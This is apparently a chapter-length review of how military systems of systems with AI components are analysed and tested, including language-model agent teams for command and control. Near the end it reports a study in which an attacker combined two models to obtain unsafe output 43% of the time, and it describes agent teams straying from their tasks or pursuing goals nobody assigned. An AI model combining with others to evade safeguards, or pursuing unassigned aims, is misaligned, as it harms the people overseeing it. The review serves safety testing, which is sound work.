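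A simulation can produce thousands of runs with hundreds of measurements each, and analysts do not know in advance which measurements matter for safety. *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly, 2006), from the University of York, describes using a learning program to search the output of simulation models for possible causes of hazards. It illustrates the approach with a military system of systems. Machine learning is the analyst's tool here, and the system under study need not include it.

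As an invented example, suppose the group of ships fires on a friendly aircraft 40 times in 10,000 simulated attacks. The learning program finds that 30 of those 40 cases occurred in the 200 runs that combined a link delay of more than three seconds with more than twelve aircraft. The rate in those runs is 15%, compared with about 0.1% in the rest.

That is a correlation, so Alexander and colleagues write of "potential" causal relationships. Long delays might merely accompany bad weather, which could be the real cause. The analyst can easily check this in a simulation by repeating the same 200 runs with a shorter delay and everything else unchanged. If the shootings stop, the delay was a cause, at least in the simulation.

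Random runs may never reach a rare hazard. If a hazard appears only when each of six settings falls within a particular tenth of its range, random sampling finds it about once in a million runs, and 3,000 runs have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Researchers at York therefore used evolutionary search to steer simulations of drone collision-avoidance software towards challenging situations (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2014, *Safety validation of sense and avoid algorithms using simulation and evolutionary search*). Such a search scores each run, for example by how close two aircraft came, then keeps the most dangerous settings and varies them. On the ships, the score could be the time between a correction's arrival and the launch. The method relies on near misses to guide the search, so it is no better than random sampling at finding a hazard that appears suddenly, with no near misses around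 it.

A search that rewards danger alone may also return absurd cases, such as five aircraft converging on one point. Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016), in *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution Using Agent-Based Simulation and Multi-Objective Search*, added a second goal, so that the search looks for encounters that reveal a fault and are likely in real air traffic. An engineer working on a warship would want to adjust that second goal, because an enemy chooses actions that would be unlikely in peacetime.

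The best available measure of what simulations leave out comes from civil aviation. *Agent-Based Modelling of Hazards in ATM* compared a list of hazards in air traffic management (ATM) with those that a set of simulation models could represent. The first set covered 50% of the hazards related to pilots' performance and 42% of those related to controllers' performance. After the modellers added more detailed models, mainly of human performance, coverage rose to 85% and 87%. Most of the hazards still missing concerned weather or fell into a miscellaneous group. A simulation without detailed models of people would therefore have missed about half of the hazards related to human performance, and its output would not have shown the gap. Even the higher percentages cover only hazards already on the list.

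### Cybernetics and battle management

In *Emergent behavior in the battle management system*, Seizovic, Thorpe and Goh (2022) look for a general theory that would let designers control emergence directly. They apply cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to the networks that distribute information among soldiers, vehicles and headquarters. They recommend agent-based simulation and Monterey Phoenix but run neither, and they mention a case study only as a possibility. They write that emergence in combined fighting systems cannot be anticipated, yet also claim that Monterey Phoenix can remove negative emergence and leave only the positive kind, which is far more than the school that developed the tool claims for it.

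*Cyber Battle Management Systems (CBMS) is Considered as Systems of Systems (SoS)* (Seizovic, Goh et al., 2024), a follow-up review, proposes a "meta-metasystem", a governing structure that coordinates several systems. According to the abstract, this structure was developed successfully, but the paper contains no test of it. The review acknowledges that the approach relies on experts, whose judgement may be biased, and does little to predict emergent behaviour. It also concludes that the viable system model, which is central to the cybernetic approach, manages variety rather than emergence.

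The most usable idea in the review is W. Ross Ashby's much older law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs at least as much variety, meaning as many possible states, as the system it controls. Applied to the ships' map, the law shows that the operator has too few responses. Tracks can be hostile, friendly, or friendly after having been hostile, but the operator can only approve or refuse. The third case requires withdrawing an approval already given, and training can't make that possible if the console has no command for it. STPA would lead to the same requirement and would also show when the operator needs the command. The battle-management papers give no evidence that their framework finds anything STPA does not.

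### Choosing a method, and what the modeller left out

The choice of method depends mostly on what engineers already know. Early in a project they have only drawings, and STPA needs little else. Activity diagrams are worth adding wherever a person has to understand and act on an AI component's output within seconds. Monterey Phoenix suits problems of order and permission that involve few participants, such as a cancellation that arrives after an approval. Simulation suits problems of quantity, such as radar load, but somebody has to supply the numbers. If nobody has measured the classifier's error rate on short dwells, the modeller has to guess it, and running the simulation more times won't correct the guess.

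The methods can also compensate for each other's limitations. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines two of them to look for automation surprises, in which an aircraft does something its pilots did not expect. A model checker examines every state of a simplified model, while a simulation samples a more detailed one. For the ships, engineers could simulate a scenario from STPA to find the delays at which it becomes dangerous, and return to the map if the simulation reveals a connection missing from it.

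Combining methods helps much less if they all start from the same omission. Suppose the first engineer to draw the map treats a track's label as a fixed property. The STPA team then has no label changes to examine. Monterey Phoenix lists every scenario, but the label stays the same in all of them, and the simulation runs a million attacks without a single correction to a label. All three analyses indicate that the design is safe because they share an error, as classifiers trained on the same data can. Having a second team draw its own map independently gives some protection. Accident reports also help, because they record events that few modellers would think to include. On *Gettysburg*, for example, a new crew took over the watch without learning that the identification equipment was faulty.

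No method can show that the list of hazards is complete. Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, write that there is no deterministic procedure for finding a system's hazards, nor an agreed definition of "hazard". Yet a safety case, the structured argument on which an assessor approves a system, typically has to claim that the developer has found them all. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly (2008), in *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems*, note that this amounts to claiming that no unknown hazards remain, which effort alone does not justify. If a system is too complicated or its technology too poorly understood, the developer may have to change the design until it can be analysed. On the ships, for example, the engineers could fix the radar dwell. The radars would follow fewer objects in a heavy attack, but the planner could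 no longer change the classifiers' input, so the engineers would have one fewer loop to analyse.

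## Testing the assembled system

Engineers can test the whole of an assembled system, but only in a small share of the conditions it may meet. Suppose the navy that owns the three ships picks ten factors that could affect their joint defence, such as the number of aircraft, the delay on the data link and the operator's workload. If each factor has three levels, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At ten live trials a day, trying each combination once would take 16 years. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to try, how often to repeat them, and which trials to run in simulation.

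### What the Pentagon's guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is guidance for government teams who test systems during development. It treats average and worst-case performance as separate questions that may need different methods.

To measure average performance, testers can use design of experiments, in which they run a small, balanced set of conditions and estimate the effect of each factor statistically. This method assumes the system behaves smoothly between the tested points. Aircraft don't always behave smoothly, but testers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a trained model's output will jump, so testers who rely on this method alone tend to overestimate how predictable the system is. For worst-case performance, the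 guidebook recommends searches in which each result determines the next test.

The guidebook also summarises a framework for systems integration from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Testers first confirm that the rest of the system is stable and that the AI component has finished its stand-alone tests. They then connect the parts in small steps and test after each one, including under conditions absent from the training data. If the component needs retraining, they have to repeat its stand-alone tests.

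Assembling the system in small steps makes faults easier to locate. If engineers connect ten parts at once and the system misbehaves, any of 45 pairs could be responsible. If they add a tenth part to nine that already work together, they can check the nine new pairs first. On the ships, engineers could connect the classifiers to the planner with the radar dwell fixed, then let the planner control the dwell. If the error rate under load rose from 5% to 20% after the second step, they would know which connection to examine.

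CDAO recommends testing teams of people and machines through free play, in which participants act without a script, because a script contains only the interactions its writer thought of. It acknowledges that no ready-made measure of emergence exists. Testers can record that something unexpected happened, but they have no standard scale for comparing two systems.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024) sets requirements for operational testing. Testers must evaluate an AI model together with the other models and components it works with, and characterise any emergent behaviour. They also keep a set of test data that the developers never see. As issued, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The excluded systems include some of those whose behaviour is hardest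 to predict.

### Getting the systems together

Testing the assembled system was difficult long before AI. In *Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2010), Dahmann, Rebovich and colleagues drew on the experience of engineers working on US military systems of systems. The main difficulty they describe is that each system has its own owner and schedule. An owner whose upgrade has passed its tests wants to field it, and will be reluctant to wait for the other systems or to withdraw the upgrade because a joint test went badly. The manager of the whole usually has no authority to require either.

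Suppose ship A's classifier receives an update every three months, ship B's every four and ship C's every six. The group then changes six times a year, and no combination of versions lasts longer than three months. A joint test that takes four months will always end after at least one classifier has been updated, so its results won't cover the current combination.

Dahmann and colleagues describe a partial remedy, the "bus stop" approach. The assembled system has fixed delivery dates, and an upgrade that misses one waits for the next. If the ships accepted updates only in June and December, testers would have six months with each combination. However, a correction that just missed the June date would wait until December, which is hard to justify if it repairs a dangerous fault.

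Assembling every system for a test, along with scenarios and instruments to record the results, can also be prohibitively expensive. The US missile-defence programme reduced the cost by adding joint events to tests already scheduled for individual systems. Practitioners valued simulation but made limited use of it because they lacked skilled staff, data, money and sufficiently realistic tools.

Dahmann and colleagues conclude that fully testing a system of systems before deployment is often unrealistic. They recommend that testers concentrate on the changes most likely to harm a mission and combine evidence from live tests, models and linked laboratories. Testers can then give users a list of capabilities and limitations instead of a pass or a fail. For the ships, one entry might be that the joint defence works with up to twelve aircraft but has not been tested with more.

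### Covering every pair of settings

Combinatorial interaction testing reduces the number of trials by assuming that most failures depend on only a few factors at once. If a failure occurs whenever the link is slow and many aircraft are present, testers can find it with any trial that combines those two settings, whatever the other eight settings are. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine possible combinations of settings, which makes 405 combinations to cover. Each trial covers 45 of them, so a few well-chosen trials can cover them all.

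The plan for such a set of trials is a covering array. The one below covers every pair in 15 runs. Each digit is the level of one factor, so in run 2 the first three factors are at level 1 and the next three at level 2.

| Run | Factors 1–3 | Factors 4–6 | Factors 7–8 | Factors 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 2 2 | 3 3 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 | 3 3 3 | 3 3 | 2 2 |
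| 4 | 2 2 2 | 1 1 1 | 2 2 | 2 2 |
| 5 | 2 2 2 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 | 1 1 |
| 6 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 1 1 | 3 3 |
| 7 | 3 3 3 | 1 1 1 | 3 3 | 3 3 |
| 8 | 3 3 3 | 2 2 2 | 1 1 | 2 2 |
| 9 | 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 | 2 2 | 1 1 |
| 10 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 | 1 2 |
| 11 | 1 3 2 | 1 3 2 | 1 3 | 1 3 |
| 12 | 2 1 3 | 2 1 3 | 2 1 | 2 1 |
| 13 | 2 3 1 | 2 3 1 | 2 3 | 2 3 |
| 14 | 3 1 2 | 3 1 2 | 3 1 | 3 1 |
| 15 | 3 2 1 | 3 2 1 | 3 2 | 3 2 |

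The first nine runs cover every pair of factors from different groups, and every pair within a group where both factors have the same level. The last six add the pairs within a group where the levels differ. At ten runs a day, the navy would finish all fifteen in a day and a half.

So few runs are not enough if a failure needs more than two factors at once. Four factors at three levels have 81 combinations, so 15 runs leave at least 66 untested. The *Gettysburg* shoot-down involved at least four conditions, from faulty identification equipment to a recent change of watch. An array that covers pairs would include every pair of these conditions, but probably not all four together.

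Testers can cover larger combinations of factors if they accept more runs. For ten factors at three levels each, 243 runs are enough to cover every combination of levels for any four factors. That is less than half a percent of the 59,049 runs needed to test every possible combination, but it would take more than three weeks of live trials for each version of the software.

*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) points out that the number of runs in a covering array grows only logarithmically with the number of factors. It also notes two limitations, that testers have to know which factors matter and that they have to divide continuous quantities into levels. If the link delay is set to 0, 2 or 8 seconds, the tests will miss a fault that appears only between 3 and 4 seconds. A covering array can also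 show that a failure exists without identifying which pair of levels caused it.

The guarantee holds only if the harmful pair causes a failure every time, but AI components may fail only some of the time. A classifier, for example, may err on one track in five under the same conditions. Some pairs occur only once in the 15 runs, so testers would miss such a failure 80% of the time. In the 243-run design, each combination of four occurs three times, and testers would still miss the failure 51% of the time. Language-model agents have the same problem because their answers can vary from run to run.

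### A search-and-rescue vessel

*Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, a 2025 Norwegian study by Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, gives a more realistic picture of what a small set of runs can find. The researchers applied design of experiments to an autonomous boat from the defence and technology company Kongsberg, using the company's own simulator. The boat had to find a vessel in distress, and a combination of settings counted as harmful emergence if the boat unexpectedly failed to find it. This definition is looser than one based on interactions between parts, and the paper describes no learned component.

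The researchers began with 12 factors, including wind, waves, visibility, camera settings and the vessel's distance from its reported position. Testing each factor at two levels gives 4,096 possible combinations, of which they ran 16. They then used regression to estimate how much each factor changed the result. Six of the 12 factors had an effect, and distance had the largest. The boat found the vessel in 75% of runs when the vessel was at its reported position and in none when it was 5 km away.

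The regression explained 93% of the variation in the results. The researchers took this as a sign that its estimates were trustworthy, but a model with 12 effects fitted to 16 results would explain 80% on average even if the results were random. The design was also too small to separate the effect of one factor from the combined effects of pairs of other factors. The screen was a reasonable way to choose what to examine next, but it could not show that the other six factors were harmless.

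Next, the researchers varied six environmental factors across five levels each and tested 25 combinations at each of two camera resolutions. The boat failed once at low resolution and seven times at high resolution, although an operator might well assume that a sharper picture would help. They then used sets of eight runs to examine narrower ranges around settings where the company's experts were unsure what would happen.

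With the high-resolution camera, six of the eight runs in one area failed. To check, the researchers ran all 64 combinations in that area, and 40 failed. The eight runs had given a fair idea of the failure rate (75%, against 62.5% for all 64) but had identified only six of the 40 failing combinations. The full set also showed interactions among three or more factors, which the researchers had expected to be insignificant when they chose their design.

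With the low-resolution camera, one of eight runs failed. The researchers then tested settings closer to those of the failed run to find the limits of the failure region. Every run succeeded when they shifted each setting by 0.16% of its range, but every run failed when they shifted each by 0.08%. They concluded that the region was small and that the boat was robust with this camera.

That conclusion is doubtful. If the region were a six-dimensional box spanning about 0.3% of the range in each dimension, it would occupy roughly one part in 10¹⁵ of the space, and eight runs would have almost no chance of hitting it. More probably, there are many such pockets, or this one is a thin sliver that extends a long way in some direction the runs did not follow. Either would mean that the boat fails more often than the result suggests. The Pentagon guidebook warns testers to expect this kind of sudden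 change from trained models.

The whole study took 259 runs, whereas testing every combination at each stage would have taken 52,315. Haugen and colleagues report that the usual approach of starting from good conditions and changing one factor at a time would have found none of the failures. They consider their method generally suitable for systems that are not safety-critical when resources are limited. A navy could use it to find problem areas in the ships' joint defence early, but not to show that the defence has no problems.

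### Searching for the boundary

Adaptive search uses each result to choose the next run. Suppose the defence succeeds against a simulated attack on the ships when the link has no delay and fails when the delay is 8 seconds. Testers try 4 seconds, and the defence fails. It then succeeds at 2 and 3 seconds, fails at 3.5 and succeeds at 3.25. After seven runs in total, the testers know that the boundary lies between 3.25 and 3.5 seconds. Testing every quarter of a second from 0 to 8 would have taken 33 runs.

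A boundary search looks for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the system's behaviour. With many factors, the boundary is a surface instead of a point, so a program has to choose the test runs. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, picks a run whose predicted outcome is least certain, adds the result and repeats. This produces a map of where the system can be used. The evolutionary search that researchers used on drone collision avoidance looks for the most dangerous runs instead.

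A defence example is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues explain that military ranges can carry out very few live tests of increasingly complex autonomous systems. A live test whose outcome is already certain wastes one of them. RAPT therefore selects a few scenarios near the thresholds where the vehicle's behaviour changes. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a University of Maryland dissertation on the algorithms behind RAPT, reports that naval test facilities use the tool on uncrewed underwater vehicles to find conditions that cause faults in their safety behaviour.

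For the ships, a sea trial at a delay of 3.4 seconds would be more useful than one at zero, because it would show whether the real boundary matches the simulated one. But the five-run search assumed that there was only one boundary, so it would have missed any failure of the defence between 1.1 and 1.2 seconds. The boat's tiny failing region shows that failures can occupy such a small range, and the guidebook warns that a trained model's failures may be scattered throughout the space instead of lying at its edges. Some runs therefore have to test conditions that the search classified as safe.

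The Department of Defense guidebook notes that the automated tools for this kind of testing all require an approved simulator. Building one for three ships with different owners may be the hardest part of the testing.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Finding a failure may take only one run, but measuring a success rate takes many. Suppose the group stops 90% of simulated attacks, and the navy wants to know whether a retrained classifier has lowered this to 85%. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of runs for each version is then approximately

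(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference to be detected. Testing both versions would take about 1,360 runs in total, or 136 days at ten live trials a day. By then, at least one of the three ships would have received another update.

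This is a different problem from ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 trials. Large differences take far fewer runs to detect than small ones. If the new classifier lowered the success rate to 70%, about 60 runs of each version would be enough. A short series of live trials can therefore detect a disastrous update but not a moderately harmful one.

Design of experiments lets testers use the same runs for several comparisons. If they also want to compare heavy and light attacks, they can run half of each version's trials under each kind of attack, rather than adding another 1,360 runs. They can add further factors in the same way, provided the design stays balanced.

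The saving is smallest for interactions. Suppose the navy asks whether the update lowers success by five percentage points more in heavy attacks than in light ones. Testers must compare two differences, each based on half the runs and subject to its own random error. Detecting an interaction of this size takes about four times as many runs, or roughly 5,400. A programme with just enough trials to measure the effect of each factor will usually have too few to measure interactions.

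### More runs or more realism

Lanus and colleagues build their framework around the trade-off between the number of test runs and their realism. Testers run many cheap tests on components and fewer as the assembly becomes more complete and realistic. At each stage they consider which technical fields the system involves, what level of the assembly they are testing, and how much they can learn from each run. Testing continues after deployment because the system may learn or its mission may change.

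One example is a hypothetical satellite network that monitors shipping. Testers first run the AI algorithm through a covering array of vessel types, sizes and locations, then add runs where its performance is uncertain. They sort these scenarios by how well the algorithm did and use a selection to test a complete satellite with simulated sensor inputs. Finally, several ground crews operate the deployed network in the same set of scenarios, so that testers can separate the effect of the crew from that of the conditions.

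A plan along these lines for the three ships might look like this. The numbers of runs are invented, except those for the two covering arrays.

| Stage | What is real | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded tracks | The classifiers | 100,000 |
| Simulated attacks | All the software | 10,000 |
| Consoles linked ashore | Software, computers and operators | 243 |
| Trials at sea | Everything except the enemy | 15 |

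Testers can skip more trials when parts of the system are identical. If the three ships had the same equipment and software, a trial with A in front would be equivalent to one with B in front, so testers would need only one of them. Lanus and colleagues note that standard tools generate such duplicates anyway. The trials are no longer equivalent once one ship has learned something different or suffered damage.

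The paper leaves open whether results from lower stages predict mission success, and it reports no trial of the framework. The answer matters because testers use each stage to decide what to leave out of the next. If the simulator wrongly shows that heavy rain is harmless, nobody will schedule a sea trial in heavy rain, and the error will survive every later stage. A navy could guard against this by choosing a few sea-trial conditions at random, including some the simulation rated safe.

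### The X-62A

The US Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, took AI pilots from simulation to a real dogfight in about three years. In August 2020, AI pilots from eight teams fought one another in simulated F-16s. The winner, which Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning, then beat an experienced human pilot in all five simulated fights. But the AI received exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors cannot supply.

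In December 2022, AI pilots flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can control while safety pilots on board stand ready to take over. The opponents were still simulated. The test team reported no major problems, although the aircraft behaved differently in some respects from the simulation. Further simulation could not have revealed those differences, because the simulator was inaccurate.

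A crewed F-16 replaced the simulated opponent in September 2023. This added the risk of a collision, so the programme could test whether an AI pilot would follow safety rules when flying close to another aircraft that was reacting to it. DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights, but it did not disclose who won.

Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Such rapid correction is a strength of the programme, but it means the flights tested a series of different systems. Even if one unchanged version had completed all 21 flights successfully, that would rule out only a failure rate above about 13%, with 95% confidence. The flights were good at exposing differences between the simulator and the aircraft, but they provided little evidence of how often the final version would fail.

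### Uncrewed wingmen

The X-62A team could change the aircraft's software and the AI pilots together. The US Air Force divides this work between companies for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, which uses mission software from Collins Aerospace. Anduril builds the YFQ-44A, for which the Air Force chose software from Shield AI. A government-owned standard specifies how the mission software connects to the aircraft, so that the Air Force can replace either one without replacing the other.

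The two aircraft first flew in August and October 2025, in flights that tested the airframes and their basic flight controls. In early 2026 the programme began flights with the separately supplied mission software. These tested whether decisions made by one company's software produce the intended movements in another company's aircraft, which neither supplier could test alone. A successful flight shows that the two products can exchange commands, but it provides much less evidence about how they handle unusual commands or what happens when one product rejects a command from the other.

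Suppose the mission software orders a 5 g turn at 200 metres per second, but the flight controls limit the turn to 3 g because the aircraft is carrying a heavy load. After two seconds, the aircraft is about 40 metres from the position the mission software calculated. If the standard does not require the flight controls to report the limit, both products meet their specifications. In a test with one aircraft, the error might look like a slightly wide turn, but in close formation it could cause a collision. Testers would therefore have to combine a heavy load, a hard turn and a nearby aircraft, using simulated neighbours before real ones.

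## Teams of language-model agents in command and control

Armed forces have begun to buy teams of language-model agents for command and control, the work of planning operations and directing forces. Each agent is a language model connected to a memory, to tools such as databases and sensors, and to a control loop that lets it work towards a goal step by step. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the goal into tasks, delegates them to subagents and combines their answers. The agents often send each other ordinary sentences, whereas the mission software and flight controls of an uncrewed jet exchange commands in a fixed format that testers can look up.

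### What is being built

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War, announced a programme called Agent Network on 25 June 2026. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The programme builds on Palantir's command-and-control software and on software for coordinating agents from Lumbra, a smaller company. MeriTalk reports that the agents will also support operational planning and "predictive targeting".

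According to the announcement, Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. This leaves the final choice to a commander, but only among the options shown on screen. The department promises rigorous testing but does not say how it will test. As issued, its 2024 manual for operational testing excluded generative AI until suitable procedures matured. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

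Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, which draws on reporting by Wired, describes a closed test by the company Scout AI in California. Someone typed a command into the company's Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models about a tenth that size, which ran on a ground vehicle and several drones. The smaller models sent commands to the steering and flight-control software. With no human intervention after the typed command, the vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge.

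The company says the system needs at least another year of development before it is ready to deploy. The demonstration showed that such a chain of delegation can work, but one success against a parked truck provides almost no evidence of how often it would fail. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who favours military use of AI, told Wired that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely.

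### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

In August 2026, Richard, Frase and colleagues examined whether existing test methods could justify confidence in systems like these, in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 distinct test practices. By asking what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, they identified eight assumptions, and they argue that agents weaken all of them.

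| What the tests assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try one case from each | An agent assembles its actions as it goes, so similar requests can lead to very different actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent decides which sources to query |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | New tools, data feeds and subagents can join after certification |
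| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on the last, so small differences can grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | The agent's memory changes even when its software does not |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| The system is composable | Each agent's inputs include text that other agents have just written |
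| An operator can supervise the system | The agents may act too fast, or change too much, for the operator to follow |

The first assumption fails in an example about allocating forces. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals fall in the same class because both reassign a unit, so a tester who samples one case from each class could approve the first and never see the second.

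Testers can't avoid this by listing every possible sequence of actions, because an agent with three reasonable choices at each of 20 steps has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible paths. Testers who mark only the final recommendation would give full credit to an agent that recommended the right unit after querying a database it had no authority to use.

When the agent chooses its own sources, testers also lose some control over the experiment. Suppose they want to know how jamming affects the three ships' air picture, but the agent queries a satellite feed only when there is jamming. Any difference in the results then reflects both the jamming and the change of source, and testers need many more runs to separate the two.

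An agent that maintains the air picture across several watches carries its own guesses forward in memory along with the observations. An officer who takes over the watch may be unable to tell them apart. This memory builds up after the agent has been tested, but no rule requires a new test because the software version is unchanged.

Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and inferred most of these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and of test methods. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The dozen experts they interviewed came from their own professional contacts. The review is therefore good evidence of what public test guidance assumes, but it doesn't measure how much less informative a test result becomes when an assumption weakens. Several of the assumptions were already doubtful for simpler AI components. For example, the ships' classifiers have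 no memory and delegate nothing, yet their error rate rises when the planner changes their inputs.

### Four ways a team can go wrong

Richard and colleagues describe four ways in which a team of agents breaks composability, one of the eight assumptions. In their example of the simplest way, an orchestrator delegates a campaign plan to three subagents, which work on strikes, supply and intelligence collection. Each returns a sound plan, but the three plans assume different force positions and timelines.

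With invented figures for the three ships, the plans might look like this:

- The strike plan has the ships launch missiles at a coastal radar at 12:00 from 100 km offshore.
- The supply plan has them refuel 300 km offshore until 10:00.
- The collection plan has a drone watch the radar from 06:00 to 10:00.

The ships would have to cover 200 km in two hours, at about 54 knots, which is far faster than an ordinary warship can travel. The drone would also leave two hours before the strike. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the contradiction, because it arises only when somebody combines their plans.

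Human staffs also produce contradictory plans, but officers who work on strikes and supply talk to each other and often notice the conflicts in passing. The orchestrator replaces those conversations, so the navy has to add another way to check for conflicts. It could require every plan to state the ships' position at each hour in a fixed format, which would let a simple program compare the plans. The program would catch conflicts only between assumptions that someone thought to include in the format.

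Errors can also spread from agent to agent. Suppose the supply agent reads an old message that a tanker may be available and writes "tanker expected". The orchestrator shortens this to "tanker available", and the commander's briefing lists refuelling as confirmed. Each step makes the claim sound more certain, although no new evidence has arrived. According to Richard and colleagues, whether such an error grows or dies out depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

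Besides errors, how the agents are connected also affects when conflicts between their plans appear. If the strike agent finishes first and the supply agent has to work from its plan, the conflict over refuelling may appear early, but if all three agents work at once, it appears only at the end. The agents are identical in both cases, so testing them individually cannot predict the difference.

The remaining pathway is emergence within the assembly, in which the team does something that nobody can trace to one member. The strike agent might favour a short flight for the missiles, while the supply agent favours a large reserve of fuel. After several rounds of revision, the team could settle on a slow approach that neither agent proposed and that keeps the ships inside the enemy's range for hours. Richard and colleagues cite a distinction between emergent capabilities, where the team can do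 what no member can, and emergent goals, where the team pursues an aim that nobody assigned.

### What studies of agent teams have measured

The evidence for these pathways comes almost entirely from civilian work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) draws on more than 1,600 records of agent teams built with seven frameworks, the software kits that determine how agents are organised. Expert annotators helped analyse 150 of the records closely, which produced a list of 14 types of failure. The annotators agreed well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the larger set.

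The 14 types fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares in an earlier version of the study, based on just over 200 records:

| Group | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | An agent disobeys its task specification | 42% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores what another reported | 37% |
| Checking of results | Nobody checks the output adequately | 21% |

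The largest group of failures concerns how people set up the team, and engineers could find some of these faults by reading the instructions. Tests of a single agent are most likely to miss failures between agents. The percentages are shares of the failures and do not show how often teams fail. *AgenTracer* (2025) cites a failure rate of up to 86.7% from the same research.

That rate is probably out of date, because Cemri and colleagues analysed older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 on coding, mathematics and general tasks, and current models are far more capable. The list of failure types may stay accurate for longer. Cemri and colleagues argue, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models will not remove all the failures, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. This is plausible, but data from older models cannot confirm it. The list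 also comes from teams that shared one orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies further types of failure when agents have separate owners and private memories, such as agents never discovering that another agent has a useful capability.

Richard and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks, one by Emde and colleagues and one by Orogat and Rostam. In both, the choice of orchestration framework, the software that connects the agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model. A navy that replaces its framework should therefore expect to repeat as many tests as if it had replaced the model.

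More organisation does not always improve results. On software-writing tasks, *E2Edev* (2025) found that multi-agent frameworks strayed less from the overall requirements than a single model, but that the single model made the fewest mistakes of detail. Nearly 30% of the outputs from one framework, MetaGPT, did not use the required function names. In another, ChatDev, one agent analysed the requirements, but the agent that wrote the code received only general guidance, so details could be lost.

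Each way of arranging agents may also have its own typical failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents estimated probabilities. In a chain, later agents produced a confident answer without checking whether the earlier evidence was substantial. When agents criticised each other's work, the group abandoned a correct minority view. When they had to reach consensus, they settled near the midpoint. The paper describes only one case for each arrangement, so these cases illustrate the failures but do not show how common they are.

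A security experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gives the largest measured gap between models alone and in combination. Richard and colleagues report that an attacker obtained unsafe output less than 3% of the time by targeting either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. The attacker paired the models deliberately, so the 43% figure does not apply to a planning team. Still, the result means that a navy cannot infer a team's security from tests that attack each member separately.

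### Seven of ten effects and the noise

To tell whether a new arrangement is better, testers need to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured this on a benchmark of simulated customer-service requests, using one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents in the study recorded failed attempts in a shared store so that others could avoid them. The store was empty on the first attempt at each task, so a team with automatic warnings from the store was equivalent to a team without them on that attempt.

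Their results still differed. Over two rounds of 100 tasks, only one of the two teams succeeded on 58 of the 200 attempts. The gap in success rates was 10 percentage points in the first round and zero in the second, an average of 5 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 12). Another pair of arrangements differed by 18 points in the first round, which was statistically significant by the usual test. In the second round the order reversed and the gap was 3 points.

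Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared this range with ten improvements reported in eight papers on coordination. Seven were smaller than 12 points, one was between 12 and 15, and two were larger. Richard and colleagues conclude that the effects a test would need to detect are smaller than a team's variation from run to run.

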